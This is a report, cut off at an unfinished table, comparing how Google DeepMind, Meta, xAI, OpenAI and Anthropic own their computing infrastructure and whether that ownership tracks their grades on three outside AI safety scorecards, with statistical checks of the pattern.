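# Safety practices of integrated and independent frontier AI developers compared

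## Who owns chips, cloud and models among the five developers

Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic are frontier developers, companies that build general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability available. Each needs a very large number of specialised chips, data centres to house them and electricity to run them. Google owns most of this infrastructure, while Anthropic rents nearly all of it, largely from companies whose models compete with its own. Whether this difference affects safety is an open question. Safety here means how carefully a company tests a dangerous model, what it publishes about the tests, and whether it holds back a release when the results are bad.

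A company is vertically integrated when it owns successive stages of making and selling a product, as an oil company does when it owns wells, refineries and filling stations. In AI, the lowest stage, or layer, is chip design. Most AI chips are graphics processing units (GPUs) from Nvidia, but several companies now design their own processors and pay a manufacturer to make them. The next layer is data centres, which include the buildings, power supply and racks. Cloud sales, the renting of computing to outsiders, are a separate layer because a company can use its data centres entirely for its own work. Models are the next layer, and the last is distribution, which includes the apps, websites, phones and sales channels through which people reach a model.

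Ownership of chips, cloud services and models comes in degrees. A company can own a data centre outright, hold a minority share in it, lease it for years or rent it by the hour. This report calls a developer integrated if its corporate group also owns a large part of the chips, data centres or cloud services that its models use. It calls a developer independent if it gets most of its computing from other companies and is not part of a larger technology group. On these definitions, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI are integrated, and OpenAI and Anthropic are independent, though some of them fit their label much more clearly than others.

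### Google, Meta and xAI

Google DeepMind is the AI laboratory of Google, the main business of the holding company Alphabet. Google has designed its own AI chips, tensor processing units (TPUs), for about a decade. It owns the TPU architecture, according to a Tom's Hardware report on a supply deal between Google, the chip company Broadcom and Anthropic. Until recently, outsiders could use TPUs only by renting them through Google's cloud. In July 2026, Google's executives told investors that the chips were becoming a hardware business too (Ghoshal, 2026, *Google is selling TPUs so enterprises can run AI on premises*).

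Google's rivals are among the buyers of its TPUs. The chips already run in Meta's data centres, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google’s TPUs for AI workloads now run in Meta's data centers*. In October 2026, OpenAI said it planned to buy TPUs, and Oracle became the first large cloud company outside Google to offer them. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports both events and a 103% year-on-year rise in Google Cloud's third-quarter revenue. Google can also reach users through its own services, which include Search, YouTube, Android, Chrome and Gmail, according to Alphabet's annual reports. However, Google does not meet all of its own computing needs and reportedly leases computing from SpaceX, according to Gerut (2026), in *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company*.

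Meta owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, which have billions of users according to its annual reports, and it has built its computing mainly to serve them. It announced the first of its own AI chips, the Meta Training and Inference Accelerator, in 2023, and runs them alongside chips from other companies. Its data centres are among the largest anywhere, but it does not fully own all of them. In October 2025 Meta and the investment firm Blue Owl Capital announced a joint venture to own the Hyperion campus in Louisiana. Funds that Blue Owl manages took 80% and Meta 20%, and Meta leases the campus from the venture. The News International's *Meta to launch Cloud business to monetize excess AI computing power* (2026) also describes Meta as a key customer of CoreWeave and Nebius, which rent out AI chips.

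Meta has lacked a cloud business. Bloomberg reported on 1 July 2026 that the company was building one to sell spare capacity, according to *Meta wants to rent out its spare AI compute* (Stanciuc, 2026). About a week later, Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, confirmed that the company was exploring the idea (Dina, 2026, *Zuckerberg*).

xAI reached its position by merger. Elon Musk founded it in 2023 to build the Grok models. It acquired X, the social network that used to be Twitter, on 28 March 2025, and SpaceX, Musk's rocket and satellite company, acquired xAI on 2 February 2026. Both dates come from SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its stock market listing. The AI company now goes by the name SpaceXAI, as MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Tops 2026 AI Safety Index* notes.

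SpaceX's AI computing sits in two complexes, Colossus and Colossus II. SpaceX wrote in its prospectus, quoted in Willison (2026), that it was training Grok 5 at Colossus II while also renting capacity at both complexes to Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month through May 2029. At that rate Anthropic pays $3.75 billion a quarter. Gerut puts the AI segment's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at $7.56 billion, which also includes revenue from Grok and X. SpaceX, an integrated developer, may therefore get about half of its AI segment's revenue from renting computing to an independent one.

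SpaceX owns the GPUs in these complexes but buys them from Nvidia. It plans to fabricate its own AI chips under the name Terafab, which Analysys Mason's *SpaceX IPO* (2026) covers. SpaceX invested $18.37 billion in the second quarter of 2026, including $15.83 billion in its AI segment, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). The segment's capital expenditure in the third quarter was $16.44 billion, according to EconoTimes' *SpaceX AI Segment Posts $7.56 Billion in Revenue, $16.44 Billion in Capex* (2026).

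### OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI owns its GPT models and ChatGPT, one of the most widely used AI products, which by the company's own count had 800 million weekly users in October 2025. For chips and cloud, it works with partners. In January 2025 it announced Stargate, a plan with SoftBank, Oracle and the investment firm MGX to invest up to $500 billion in American data centres over four years. At the first site, in Abilene, Texas, the developer Crusoe builds the data centres and Oracle supplies the computing, so OpenAI is closer to a main tenant than an owner. In October 2025 OpenAI and Broadcom announced 10 gigawatts of AI chips that OpenAI would design and Broadcom would help develop, with deployment planned to start in the second half of 2026 and finish by the end of 2029. That same month OpenAI committed to buy $250 billion of cloud services from Microsoft. OpenAI's plan, a year later,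 to buy Google's TPUs suggests that its own chips will not meet its needs soon.

Anthropic's position is easier to document because it filed its own prospectus in October 2026. Anthropic trains and runs its Claude models on Amazon's Trainium chips, Google's TPUs and Nvidia's GPUs, and calls Amazon its primary cloud provider and training partner. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) adds AMD's GPUs to the list and describes software Anthropic built to move work between chips and suppliers, partly to depend less on any one of them. The cloud companies own the data centres and chips (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*).

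The total that Anthropic has committed to spend on computing depends on what is counted. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) gives the minimum it owes even if it leaves the capacity idle. Google's share of that minimum is $121.3 billion, Amazon's is $110 billion and Microsoft's is $44.9 billion. Kahn puts total cloud commitments at $475 billion or more, including SpaceX and smaller suppliers, and at up to $750 billion with chip leases.

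These suppliers are also shareholders in Anthropic. Amazon had invested $18 billion by June 2026, and Google holds an option on up to $10 billion of shares, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google's $10 Billion Option* (2026). Fortune (2026) names Microsoft and Nvidia among the other backers. Their shares mostly carry no vote. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the holders of its non-voting class as primarily strategic business partners. The contracts give them other leverage. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, found that Google can tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets and that Amazon's stake is capped at 12%. Broadcom will accept up to $42 billion of Anthropic's debt in place of cash rent for chips.

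Anthropic is moving, in a limited sense, towards sites of its own. Under a programme called Anthropic Direct, partners find the land and power and manage the data centres, and Anthropic leases the computing inside. Forlini puts the rent at $125.2 billion over five years. This is still far from ownership. According to Global Data Center Hub's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (2026), the company spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, against $321.4 billion of leases signed but not yet begun. SpaceX's AI segment spent more than thirty times that $482 million in a single quarter.

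Anthropic also relies partly on other companies for distribution. EconoTimes reports that marketplaces run by the cloud companies brought in 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11% in 2023.

### The five companies layer by layer

The table gives the position as of December 2026. Where the latest firm information is older, the cell carries its date.

| Developer | Chip design | Data centres | Cloud sales | Models | Distribution |
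|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Google's own TPUs, per Tom's Hardware | Google owns them, per Kahn; reportedly leases some capacity from SpaceX, per Gerut | Google Cloud, per Parekh | Own, per MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East | Search, Android, YouTube and others, per Alphabet's annual reports |
| Meta | Own accelerators, per Meta's 2023 announcement; also Google's TPUs, per Tom's Hardware | Owns, leases through a joint venture (Meta and Blue Owl, October 2025) and rents, per The News International | Exploring sales in July 2026, per Dina | Own, per MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East | Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, per Meta's annual reports |
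| xAI | Buys from Nvidia, per Forlini; fabrication plans, per Analysys Mason | Colossus and Colossus II, per Willison | Rents capacity to Anthropic, per Willison | Grok, per Gerut | X, per SpaceX |
| OpenAI | Own design in progress (OpenAI and Broadcom, October 2025); plans to buy TPUs, per Parekh | Partners' sites, per the Stargate announcement of January 2025 | A buyer, per its October 2025 agreement with Microsoft | Own, per MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East | ChatGPT, per OpenAI's October 2025 user count |
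| Anthropic | Uses chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD, per Forlini | Rents and leases, per Global Data Center Hub | A buyer from three large clouds, per Sean | Claude, per Kahn | Direct sales, plus cloud marketplaces for 48% of revenue, per EconoTimes |

All five developers build models, but they differ in which other layers they hold. Google is present at every layer. Meta and xAI each hold four of the five layers; Meta plans to add cloud sales, and xAI plans to add chips. OpenAI holds two and has projects under way in chips and data centres. Anthropic holds its models and roughly half of its route to customers.

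### Where the labels are open to dispute

Whether Meta counts as integrated depends on why integration matters. Meta clearly qualifies if what matters is control over computing. If what matters is a second income from selling computing, which lets a company profit even when its own model is late, Meta had no such income when Zuckerberg spoke in July 2026, and its plans to sell computing could still change. Investors still took the plans seriously. The News International reports that Meta's shares rose more than 10% on the news, while CoreWeave's fell 10.8% and Nebius's fell 12.4%.

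xAI is the harder case. Before February 2026 it already owned Colossus and X, so it met the ownership half of the definition, yet it was a young company living on investors' money with no large profitable parent. In that respect it resembled OpenAI and Anthropic. SpaceX's accountants treated the merger as a deal between companies under common control, since Musk controlled both, which suggests that less changed on the day than the word "acquired" implies. Anything xAI did in 2024 or 2025 is therefore weak evidence about what membership of a big technology group does to a developer. It is better evidence about owning one's own data centres.

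OpenAI is becoming more integrated. It designs its own chips and uses sites built to its order, and a company that does this will at some point stop being independent in any useful sense. OpenAI had not reached that point when it agreed to buy $250 billion of Microsoft's services, and it was still seeking Google's chips in October 2026. The same question about independence applies to Anthropic Direct, which is at an earlier stage.

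These doubts matter because the sample has only five companies. If integration had nothing to do with safety and the companies' order on a scorecard were random, OpenAI and Anthropic would still take the top two places one time in ten, since there are ten ways to pick two companies out of five. Moving a single company to the other group can make an apparent pattern disappear.

The integrated and independent developers also have commercial ties. Google supplies Anthropic, funds it and competes with it, and SpaceX earns a large part of its AI revenue from Anthropic. Both would lose a valuable customer if Anthropic failed.

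### Terms for comparing safety conduct

A safety framework is a company's published policy on how it will identify, measure and limit severe risks from its models, such as help with biological weapons or the loss of human control over an AI system. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) assessed the frameworks that twelve companies had published by then. OpenAI's is called the Preparedness Framework, Anthropic's the Responsible Scaling Policy and Google DeepMind's the Frontier Safety Framework. Frameworks are no longer purely voluntary, because California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish one and sets fines of up to $1 million for breaking it.

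Most frameworks center on capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that call for stronger safeguards. For example, a threshold might be the point at which a model could seriously help a person with basic training make a pathogen. Stelling and colleagues describe the ideal form as an if-then rule based on two measurements. A key risk indicator measures how dangerous the model is, and a key control indicator measures how well the safeguards work. If the risk indicator crosses its threshold, the control indicator must reach a level that the company set in advance.

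If the safeguards cannot reach that level, the company should stop, and a promise to do so is called a pause commitment. Some frameworks weaken this promise with a competitor condition, a clause that lets the company relax a safeguard or a pause because rivals do not apply the same one. Stelling and colleagues found that several companies measure risk relative to their competitors, and warned that standards could then fall everywhere at once.

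A model card is a document that a company publishes with a model to report its tests, limits and safeguards; long ones are called system cards. External testing is safety testing by people outside the company that built the model. Its value depends on details that a press release can leave out, such as how many days the testers had, whether they saw the model before release and whether they could publish what they found. Scorecards, in which an outside body grades several companies on the same criteria, draw heavily on all these documents. This limits the scorecards, because a company can write an excellent framework and then ignore it. Stelling and colleagues say that documented commitments may not reflect actual practice.

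### What each view predicts

Integration could improve safety practices because a group with steady income from advertising or cloud contracts can afford to delay a model, has a reputation to protect across many products, and already employs people who know how to satisfy a regulator. If it does, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI should lead the scorecards, publish model cards on time and have few lapses.

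Integration could equally weaken safety practices. A company that owns a search engine or a social network wants new models in its products by a certain date, and the staff who test for danger may rank several levels below whoever sets that date. The signs would be late or sparse model cards around product launches, and safety lapses concentrated in consumer products.

The argument that independent developers are safer rests on their founding purpose. OpenAI and Anthropic both began with missions about safe AI, and people who joined because of those missions may object or leave if leaders drift from them. If this argument is right, both companies should have better safety practices than the three integrated developers, but the difference should shrink as their commercial obligations grow.

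The counterargument is that financial pressure should make independent developers the first to soften pause commitments and add competitor conditions. By Kahn's figures, Anthropic owes at least $475 billion for cloud computing, while its customers had contracted for about $10.8 billion of future business in June 2026. Under the May agreements, SpaceX can end Anthropic's access to Colossus on 90 days' notice. Constant fundraising is less of a worry for Anthropic than it was, because Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts its cash on hand at $131 billion. But Anthropic still needs to keep growing, and Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that it will not slow the pace of development on its own.

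Alternatively, ownership may matter much less than who runs the company and who its customers are. A firm that sells mainly to businesses has customers who ask about reliability, and a chief executive who worries about catastrophe can spend money on preventing it under any owner. In that case, companies within each group should differ widely, Google DeepMind from xAI and Anthropic from OpenAI, and a company's conduct should change when its leaders or customers do. xAI allows an unusually direct test because its owner changed in February 2026 while Musk stayed in charge. If belonging to a larger corporate group matters much by itself, xAI's conduct should differ before and after that date.

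## External scorecards and whether their scores follow integration

Three outside scorecards cover Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic, and offer a first test of whether safety practices vary with ownership. The independent developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, score higher on average than the other three on every scorecard. But their lead depends heavily on whether xAI counts as integrated, and it shrinks to little or nothing in larger samples of companies.

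### How the three scorecards work

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers the widest range of conduct. The institute is a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology. It published this edition in July 2026 and listed no newer one as of early December. Its staff gathered evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026 and arranged it under 37 indicators, each describing a specific practice, such as letting outside experts test a model before release. The indicators fall into six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing. Existential safety means a company's preparation for future systems that could match or exceed human abilities and escape control.

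Seven outside experts, most of them academics, then gave each company a letter grade in each domain they knew well. The institute set no fixed weights within a domain, so a reviewer who thought one indicator mattered most could grade mainly on that. The institute converted the letters to numbers on the American college scale, where an A is 4.0 and an F is 0, and averaged the reviewers' grades in each domain. The overall score is the unweighted average of the six domain scores, so the four governance indicators together count as much as the ten on information sharing.

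Anthropic came first with 2.66, followed by OpenAI (2.28), Google DeepMind (2.01) and Meta (1.32). China's Z.ai (0.88) and Alibaba Cloud (0.87) came next, then xAI (0.65), China's DeepSeek (0.47) and France's Mistral (0.33). The numbers are more useful than the letter grades, because OpenAI's C is only 0.02 short of a C+.

The reviewers worked mostly from public documents. The institute also sent each company a 35-question survey. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered it, but xAI did not. The institute could not verify what companies said about themselves or grade practices they rarely disclose, such as how well they protect a model against theft. It keeps individual reviewers' grades confidential, so outsiders cannot tell whether a gap of 0.2 or 0.3 between two companies is larger than the disagreement among reviewers.

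The panel's outlook may also affect the results. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk and that several reviewers share its concerns. One indicator credits leaders who speak publicly about extreme risks, which probably helps companies founded out of concern about those risks. The panel still gave Anthropic a D+ for its work on existential risk, and one reviewer called its plan for reducing that risk "sensible but entirely inadequate".

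Stelling and colleagues at the nonprofit SaferAI looked only at safety frameworks. In the March 2026 version of their study, they scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A framework gets 0% on a criterion it never mentions, 25% on one it covers partially, and 100% on one it meets to the highest possible standard. Saying the company "will" do something scores higher than saying it "may consider" doing it. Two researchers did the first scoring, and two others checked it for consistency.

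The totals were low. Anthropic scored 34%, OpenAI 33%, the Emirati technology group G42 24%, Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%. Microsoft and Amazon scored 18% each, and xAI and Nvidia 16% each. The American coding start-up Magic scored 11%, the South Korean internet company Naver 10% and the Canadian developer Cohere 8%. A company that adopted the best provision among the twelve for each criterion would score 51%.

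These percentages measure whether a framework contains a commitment and how firmly the company words it, not whether the commitment is good. A company could score points for defining a capability threshold even if it set the threshold too high to catch a dangerous model. Two other details affect the comparison. Stelling and colleagues scored Anthropic's May 2025 policy, which the company replaced in February 2026, and SaferAI helped G42 write the framework that came third.

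The Future of Life Institute's and SaferAI's scorecards also overlap. For its safety-framework domain, the institute used SaferAI's indicators and drew on SaferAI's evidence, although the institute's own reviewers did the grading. If both rank a company's framework highly, their agreement is weaker evidence than two fully independent assessments would be.

The third scorecard, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), rates the openness of thirteen companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators, each worth one point. Of these, 34 concern the resources that go into a model, such as training data and computing, 30 concern the model and its release, and 36 concern its use afterwards. Two researchers scored every item separately and agreed on 89.4% of the 1,300 decisions. The companies could then contest the draft scores or disclose more, and the average score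 rose by 9.7 points. A company's result therefore partly reflects how much effort it put into replying. Google, Meta and OpenAI wrote their own initial reports, while the researchers had to assemble Anthropic's and xAI's from public material.

Anthropic scored 46, Google 41, OpenAI 35, Meta 31 and xAI 14. One passage of the paper gives 43 for Anthropic and 28 for Meta, but the thirteen scores average 40.69, the published figure, only if 46 and 31 are used. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), a summary by members of the same team, also gives 31 for Meta.

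| Developer | Group | Future of Life Institute, July 2026 (A = 4.0) | Stelling and colleagues, March 2026 | Wan and colleagues, December 2025 (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Independent | 2.66 | 34% | 46 |
| OpenAI | Independent | 2.28 | 33% | 35 |
| Google DeepMind | Integrated | 2.01 | 20% | 41 |
| Meta | Integrated | 1.32 | 21% | 31 |
| xAI | Integrated | 0.65 | 16% | 14 |

Much of the transparency index, such as its indicators on water use and payments for licensed data, has little to do with safety. Anthropic and OpenAI both disclose very little about how they build models, and each earned at most 3 of the 34 points for resources. On the ten indicators most relevant to safety, which deal directly with a model's risks and the measures taken against them, Anthropic and OpenAI earned 7 points each, Google 3, Meta 1 and xAI none. Google scored well below OpenAI on these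 indicators despite having a higher total score.

### Why the raters disagree about Meta and Google DeepMind

SaferAI puts Meta one percentage point ahead of Google DeepMind. The Future of Life Institute puts Google DeepMind 0.69 points ahead, about two steps on its letter scale. According to Stelling and colleagues, the gap is even wider at AI Lab Watch, another rating project, which gives Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%.

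They attribute the difference to what each rating group chose to measure. Meta's framework describes concrete scenarios in which a model leads to a catastrophe, and it earned 41% on that kind of risk modelling, the highest mark of the twelve. It also contains more detailed commitments to monitor models after release. Google DeepMind's framework relies more on phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary", which lowered its score. Unlike SaferAI, the other rating groups also count research output and model cards.

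The institute's domain grades support this explanation. In safety frameworks, the domain closest to SaferAI's subject, Google DeepMind has a C and Meta a C-, the smallest gap between them in any of the six domains. In information sharing the grades are B- and D+, and in current harms they are C and D-. The two scorecards' results for the frameworks are therefore roughly consistent, but their overall results differ because the institute also assessed things outside the frameworks, where Meta does much worse. The institute's ranking is the better guide to safety conduct as a whole, and SaferAI's one-point difference is too small to mean much given how much judgement goes into each mark.

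Google and Meta are ten points apart on the transparency index, but each scored higher than the other in some areas. Meta earned three of the four points for information about the model itself, because it let anyone download Llama 4 and could hardly do so without revealing basic facts about it. Google earned none of those points, but it disclosed more than Meta about how it releases models, what uses it forbids and how it reduces risks.

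All three scorecards reward disclosure to different degrees. Wan and colleagues measure only disclosure. Stelling and colleagues take published promises at face value, so a company with careful private procedures but a thin framework scores badly. The institute looks beyond documents in its current-harms domain, where its reviewers considered model test results and a record of serious incidents. Anthropic leads that domain with a B-, OpenAI and Google DeepMind tie at C, Meta has a D- and xAI has an F. This order resembles the overall ranking, so disclosure habits alone probably do not explain the ranking. The tie suggests that OpenAI's overall lead over Google DeepMind comes more from plans, policies and governance than from how their products behave.

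### The gap among the five developers

On the institute's scale, the independent developers, Anthropic and OpenAI, average (2.66 + 2.28) / 2 = 2.47. The integrated developers, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, average (2.01 + 1.32 + 0.65) / 3 = 1.33. The independent developers lead by 1.14 points, roughly the difference between a C+ and a D+.

If ownership had nothing to do with the scores, the probability of a lead this large would be 0.1. Under that assumption, any two of the five companies are equally likely to have the independent label, which gives ten possible pairs. The lead for each pair is its average score minus the average of the other three companies. Anthropic and OpenAI, the two independent companies, have the largest lead of the ten, at 1.14. Anthropic and Google DeepMind are next, at 0.92.

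This is a one-sided p-value, because it counts only leads in one direction. Integration could plausibly help or harm safety, so a fairer calculation also counts deficits of at least 1.14. That adds one more pair, since Meta and xAI average 1.33 less than the other three. Two of the ten pairs now count, which gives a two-sided p-value of 0.2. Researchers conventionally look for 0.05 or less before they treat a pattern as more than chance. Splitting five companies into two and three can never produce a value below 0.1, however large the gap, so no scorecard of these five could meet that threshold.

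A second calculation shows how much of the difference between companies' scores the labels account for. The five scores average 1.784, with Anthropic 0.876 above the average and xAI 1.134 below it. Squaring each company's distance from the average, so that positive and negative distances don't cancel out, and adding the squares gives 2.57, a measure of how spread out the scores are.

If every company had scored exactly its group's average, 2.47 for the two independent developers and 1.33 for the three integrated ones, the same steps would give a total of 1.57. Dividing that by the actual total of 2.57 gives 0.61, so the labels account for about 61% of the variance, or spread, in the scores. Nearly all of the other 39% comes from differences among the integrated developers, especially between Google DeepMind and xAI.

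Any way of dividing five companies into two groups will capture some of the spread in scores by luck. The average over all ten possible divisions is 25%, so 61% is less impressive than it sounds. It also doesn't show that integration caused the gap, because the figure would be the same if the gap were due to leadership, mission or anything else that OpenAI and Anthropic share.

The line between the groups also falls at the smallest gap in the ranking. From Anthropic down to xAI, the gaps between neighbours are 0.38, 0.27, 0.69 and 0.67. The 0.27 gap separates OpenAI from Google DeepMind, which have the same letter grade in three of the six domains. OpenAI led Google DeepMind by a similar 0.23 in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), published that December, but this adds only a little confidence because mostly the same people graded both editions. The gap below Google DeepMind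 is much larger, and Google DeepMind's score is closer to Anthropic's than to Meta's.

SaferAI's scores separate the groups far more sharply. The independent developers average 33.5% and the integrated ones 19.0%, and the integrated or independent label accounts for 95% of the variance. However, SaferAI's scores are based on documents, and one of the two high-scoring documents is a policy that Anthropic has since replaced. The independent developers also score higher on the transparency index, averaging 40.5 against 28.7, but there the label accounts for 28% of the variance, barely more than the 25% expected by chance.

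Wan and colleagues also compared which indicators each pair of companies satisfied. Google's results match OpenAI's on 78 of the 100 indicators and Anthropic's on 77, but xAI's on 71 and Meta's on 68. Google therefore resembles the independent developers more than it resembles Meta and xAI, which is the opposite of what one would expect if integration shaped what a company chooses to disclose.

### Changing xAI's label and adding more companies

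xAI has the lowest score of the five on every scorecard, so its label matters more than any other. The label is also the hardest to assign, because xAI had no large parent company until February 2026, and much of what the reviewers graded dates from before then or soon after.

If xAI is counted as independent, the institute's average scores are 1.86 for the independent developers (Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI) and 1.67 for the integrated ones (Google DeepMind and Meta). The independent developers' lead falls from 1.14 to 0.20, and the integrated and independent labels account for about 2% of the variance in scores. Five of the ten possible ways to divide the five companies into groups of three and two would give the group of three a lead at least that large. On the transparency index, the integrated developers lead with 36.0, against 31.7 for the independent ones. On SaferAI's scores, the independent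 developers keep a lead of about seven percentage points, which is the best evidence that the pattern does not depend on xAI alone.

The institute and SaferAI also scored companies beyond the five, which gives a larger sample. Among the institute's nine companies, Alibaba counts as integrated because it owns a large cloud business, and Z.ai, DeepSeek and Mistral count as independent. The five independent developers then average 1.32 and the four integrated ones 1.21. Whether a developer is integrated accounts for about 0.5% of the variance in scores, while randomly assigned labels would account for 12.5% on average. If five of the nine companies were picked at random, they would lead by at least this much in 57 of the 126 possible selections, or about 45% of the time.

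DeepSeek's label as independent is also debatable. Wan and colleagues note that the company belongs to the hedge fund High-Flyer and runs its models on its own computing cluster. Counting it as integrated changes the averages to 1.54 and 1.06 and raises the share of variance explained by the labels to about 9%, which is still below the average for random labels.

Of the twelve companies SaferAI scored, eight belong to corporate groups that own chips, data centres or cloud services. The other four, Anthropic, OpenAI, Magic and Cohere, are independent. The independent companies average 21.5% and the integrated ones 17.9%, and this division accounts for about 5% of the variance in scores. About a quarter of the possible ways to choose four of the twelve companies (125 of 495) would give the chosen four a lead at least this large.

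The range of scores among the independent companies is more informative than their average. Anthropic and OpenAI have the two highest scores of the twelve, while Cohere has the lowest and Magic the third lowest. The integrated companies all score between 10% and 24%. Renting computing power does not by itself lead a company to write a strong framework. Whatever explains the high scores of Anthropic and OpenAI must be something Cohere and Magic lack.

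The transparency index comes closest to testing the question directly, because Wan and colleagues compared established technology firms with start-ups. They published averages of 46.4 for the established firms and 35.6 for the start-ups, but the 46.4 can be reproduced only by leaving out xAI, which the paper lists among the established firms. With xAI included, the averages are almost equal, at 41.0 for the established firms and 40.4 for the start-ups. The 41.0 also depends on IBM, whose score of 95 is highlighted in Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) as the highest in the index's history. Without IBM, the established firms average 30.2.

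The table collects these comparisons. Its last column shows the share of the variance that random labels would capture on average, so an observed share suggests a pattern only if it is well above that average.

| Scores and companies | Independent average | Integrated average | Share of variance | Average share from random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, five developers | 2.47 | 1.33 | 61% | 25% |
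| Same, with xAI as independent | 1.86 | 1.67 | 2% | 25% |
| Same, all nine companies | 1.32 | 1.21 | 0.5% | 12.5% |
| Stelling and colleagues, five developers | 33.5% | 19.0% | 95% | 25% |
| Same, with xAI as independent | 27.7% | 20.5% | 23% | 25% |
| Same, all twelve companies | 21.5% | 17.9% | 5% | 9% |
| Wan and colleagues, five developers | 40.5 | 28.7 | 28% | 25% |
| Same, with xAI as independent | 31.7 | 36.0 | 4% | 25% |
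| Same, all thirteen companies | 40.4 | 41.0 | under 0.1% | 8% |

Larger samples mix very different companies. The institute notes that when it chose the companies, DeepSeek had no model in the top ten for capability. A company far from the frontier has less reason to write detailed rules about dangerous abilities. The larger samples are therefore good evidence against the general claim that independence makes a company safer, but weaker evidence about companies at the frontier.

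### Region, age and customers

Region is an obvious possible confounder, meaning a trait that goes along with the one under study and might be the real cause of a difference. Among the nine companies the institute scored, the five with American owners average 1.78 and the other four average 0.64. Whether a company's owners are American accounts for 51% of the variance in scores, about a hundred times as much as integration does.

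Part of the regional gap may come from the grading method. None of the four companies outside the United States had published a safety framework. The institute acknowledges that Chinese companies answer more to national laws and technical standards than to American-style voluntary policies. It therefore gave its reviewers a guide to Chinese regulation, but a company that relies on regulation still has fewer documents to show.

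Region also affects how to read the result for all nine companies. Z.ai, DeepSeek and Mistral pull the independent average down, and they differ from Anthropic and OpenAI in much more than ownership. Among the American-owned companies, the independent developers still lead by 1.14. Among the others, the one integrated company, Alibaba, scores 0.87, above the three independent companies' average of 0.56. SaferAI's sample includes more American companies. Among these, the independent developers (Anthropic, OpenAI and Magic) average 26.0%, and the six integrated ones average 18.2%. This gap is wider than in the full sample, but it comes from Anthropic and OpenAI, since Magic scored below all six integrated companies.

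Age could also explain the lowest grades. The three companies that failed the institute's assessment, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, all began in 2023. They average 0.48, while the six older companies average 1.67. A young company that has been catching up on capability may not have built a safety team yet, and the institute found no evidence of a meaningful one at xAI. If so, xAI's low score has more to do with its age than with its data centres. Age can explain some of the failures, but it doesn't explain the highest score, which went to Anthropic, a company only two years older than the three that failed.

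Age and region each account for about half of the variance in scores among the nine companies, but these shares overlap because some companies, such as DeepSeek and Mistral, are both young and based outside the United States. With so few companies, almost any trait that the lowest scorers share will look important, and the same caution applies to integration among the five.

The third candidate is the type of customer. Wan and colleagues classed companies that offer only direct model access for software developers as selling to businesses, those that offer only a consumer mobile app as selling to consumers, and those that offer both as hybrids. The four business sellers (IBM, Writer, AI21 Labs and Amazon) average 68 points out of 100. The seven hybrids average 30, and the two consumer companies (Meta and the image-generation company Midjourney) average 22.5.

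Dividing the thirteen companies into business sellers and everyone else accounts for 62% of the variance in their scores, while dividing them into established firms and start-ups accounts for less than 0.1%. Integration also makes little difference among the business sellers. IBM and Amazon, which own cloud services, average 67, and the start-ups Writer and AI21 Labs average 69. Wan and colleagues suggest that a business that builds a product on someone else's model takes on some of that model's risks, so it wants to know about training data, test results and safeguards before it buys. An ordinary chatbot user has little use for most of that information.

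There are reasons to doubt that this also explains safety conduct. The business sellers' advantage is greatest on disclosures about the resources that go into a model, mostly data and computing, where they earn about five times as many points as the other companies. They also do better on the ten indicators about risks and safeguards, averaging 6.0 points against 2.3 for the rest, but the hybrids Anthropic and OpenAI earned 7 each, more than any business seller except IBM. Some business sellers may also have less to lose from openness. IBM put the total cost of its Granite 3 8B model at $10 million, and a company that spends so little on a model gives away less by describing how it made it.

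SaferAI's scores do not show the same advantage. Cohere sells mainly to businesses, and its framework scores lowest of the twelve. Amazon and Microsoft, which have large cloud businesses, both score 18%, the median. Corporate customers may care about copyright and reliability without asking what a supplier would do if its model could help make a biological weapon.

Wan and colleagues' rule also cannot separate most of the five developers, because Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI all count as hybrids, though their scores range from 14 to 46. A finer measure, such as the share of revenue from businesses, might distinguish Anthropic from xAI. Stanford HAI draws a simpler conclusion from the spread: openness depends mainly on how much each company chooses to prioritize it, and much less on industry-wide incentives.

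## Published safety frameworks

Four of the five developers have replaced the safety frameworks that SaferAI scored. The newer frameworks focus on largely the same dangers but differ on what a company must do when one of its models becomes dangerous, especially whether it must ever stop. Anthropic, the first company to promise a pause, now makes that promise depend on what its competitors do.

### The five documents

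Anthropic published the first framework in September 2023, and OpenAI followed that December. Google DeepMind's came third, in May 2024, according to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis of the latest version. Meta and xAI published theirs in February 2025, the deadline all five companies had accepted at a summit in Seoul the year before. xAI met the deadline only with a draft, which covered only future models not yet in development. In the draft, xAI (2025) promised a revised version within three months, but the revision took six.

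| Developer | First framework | Latest known version |
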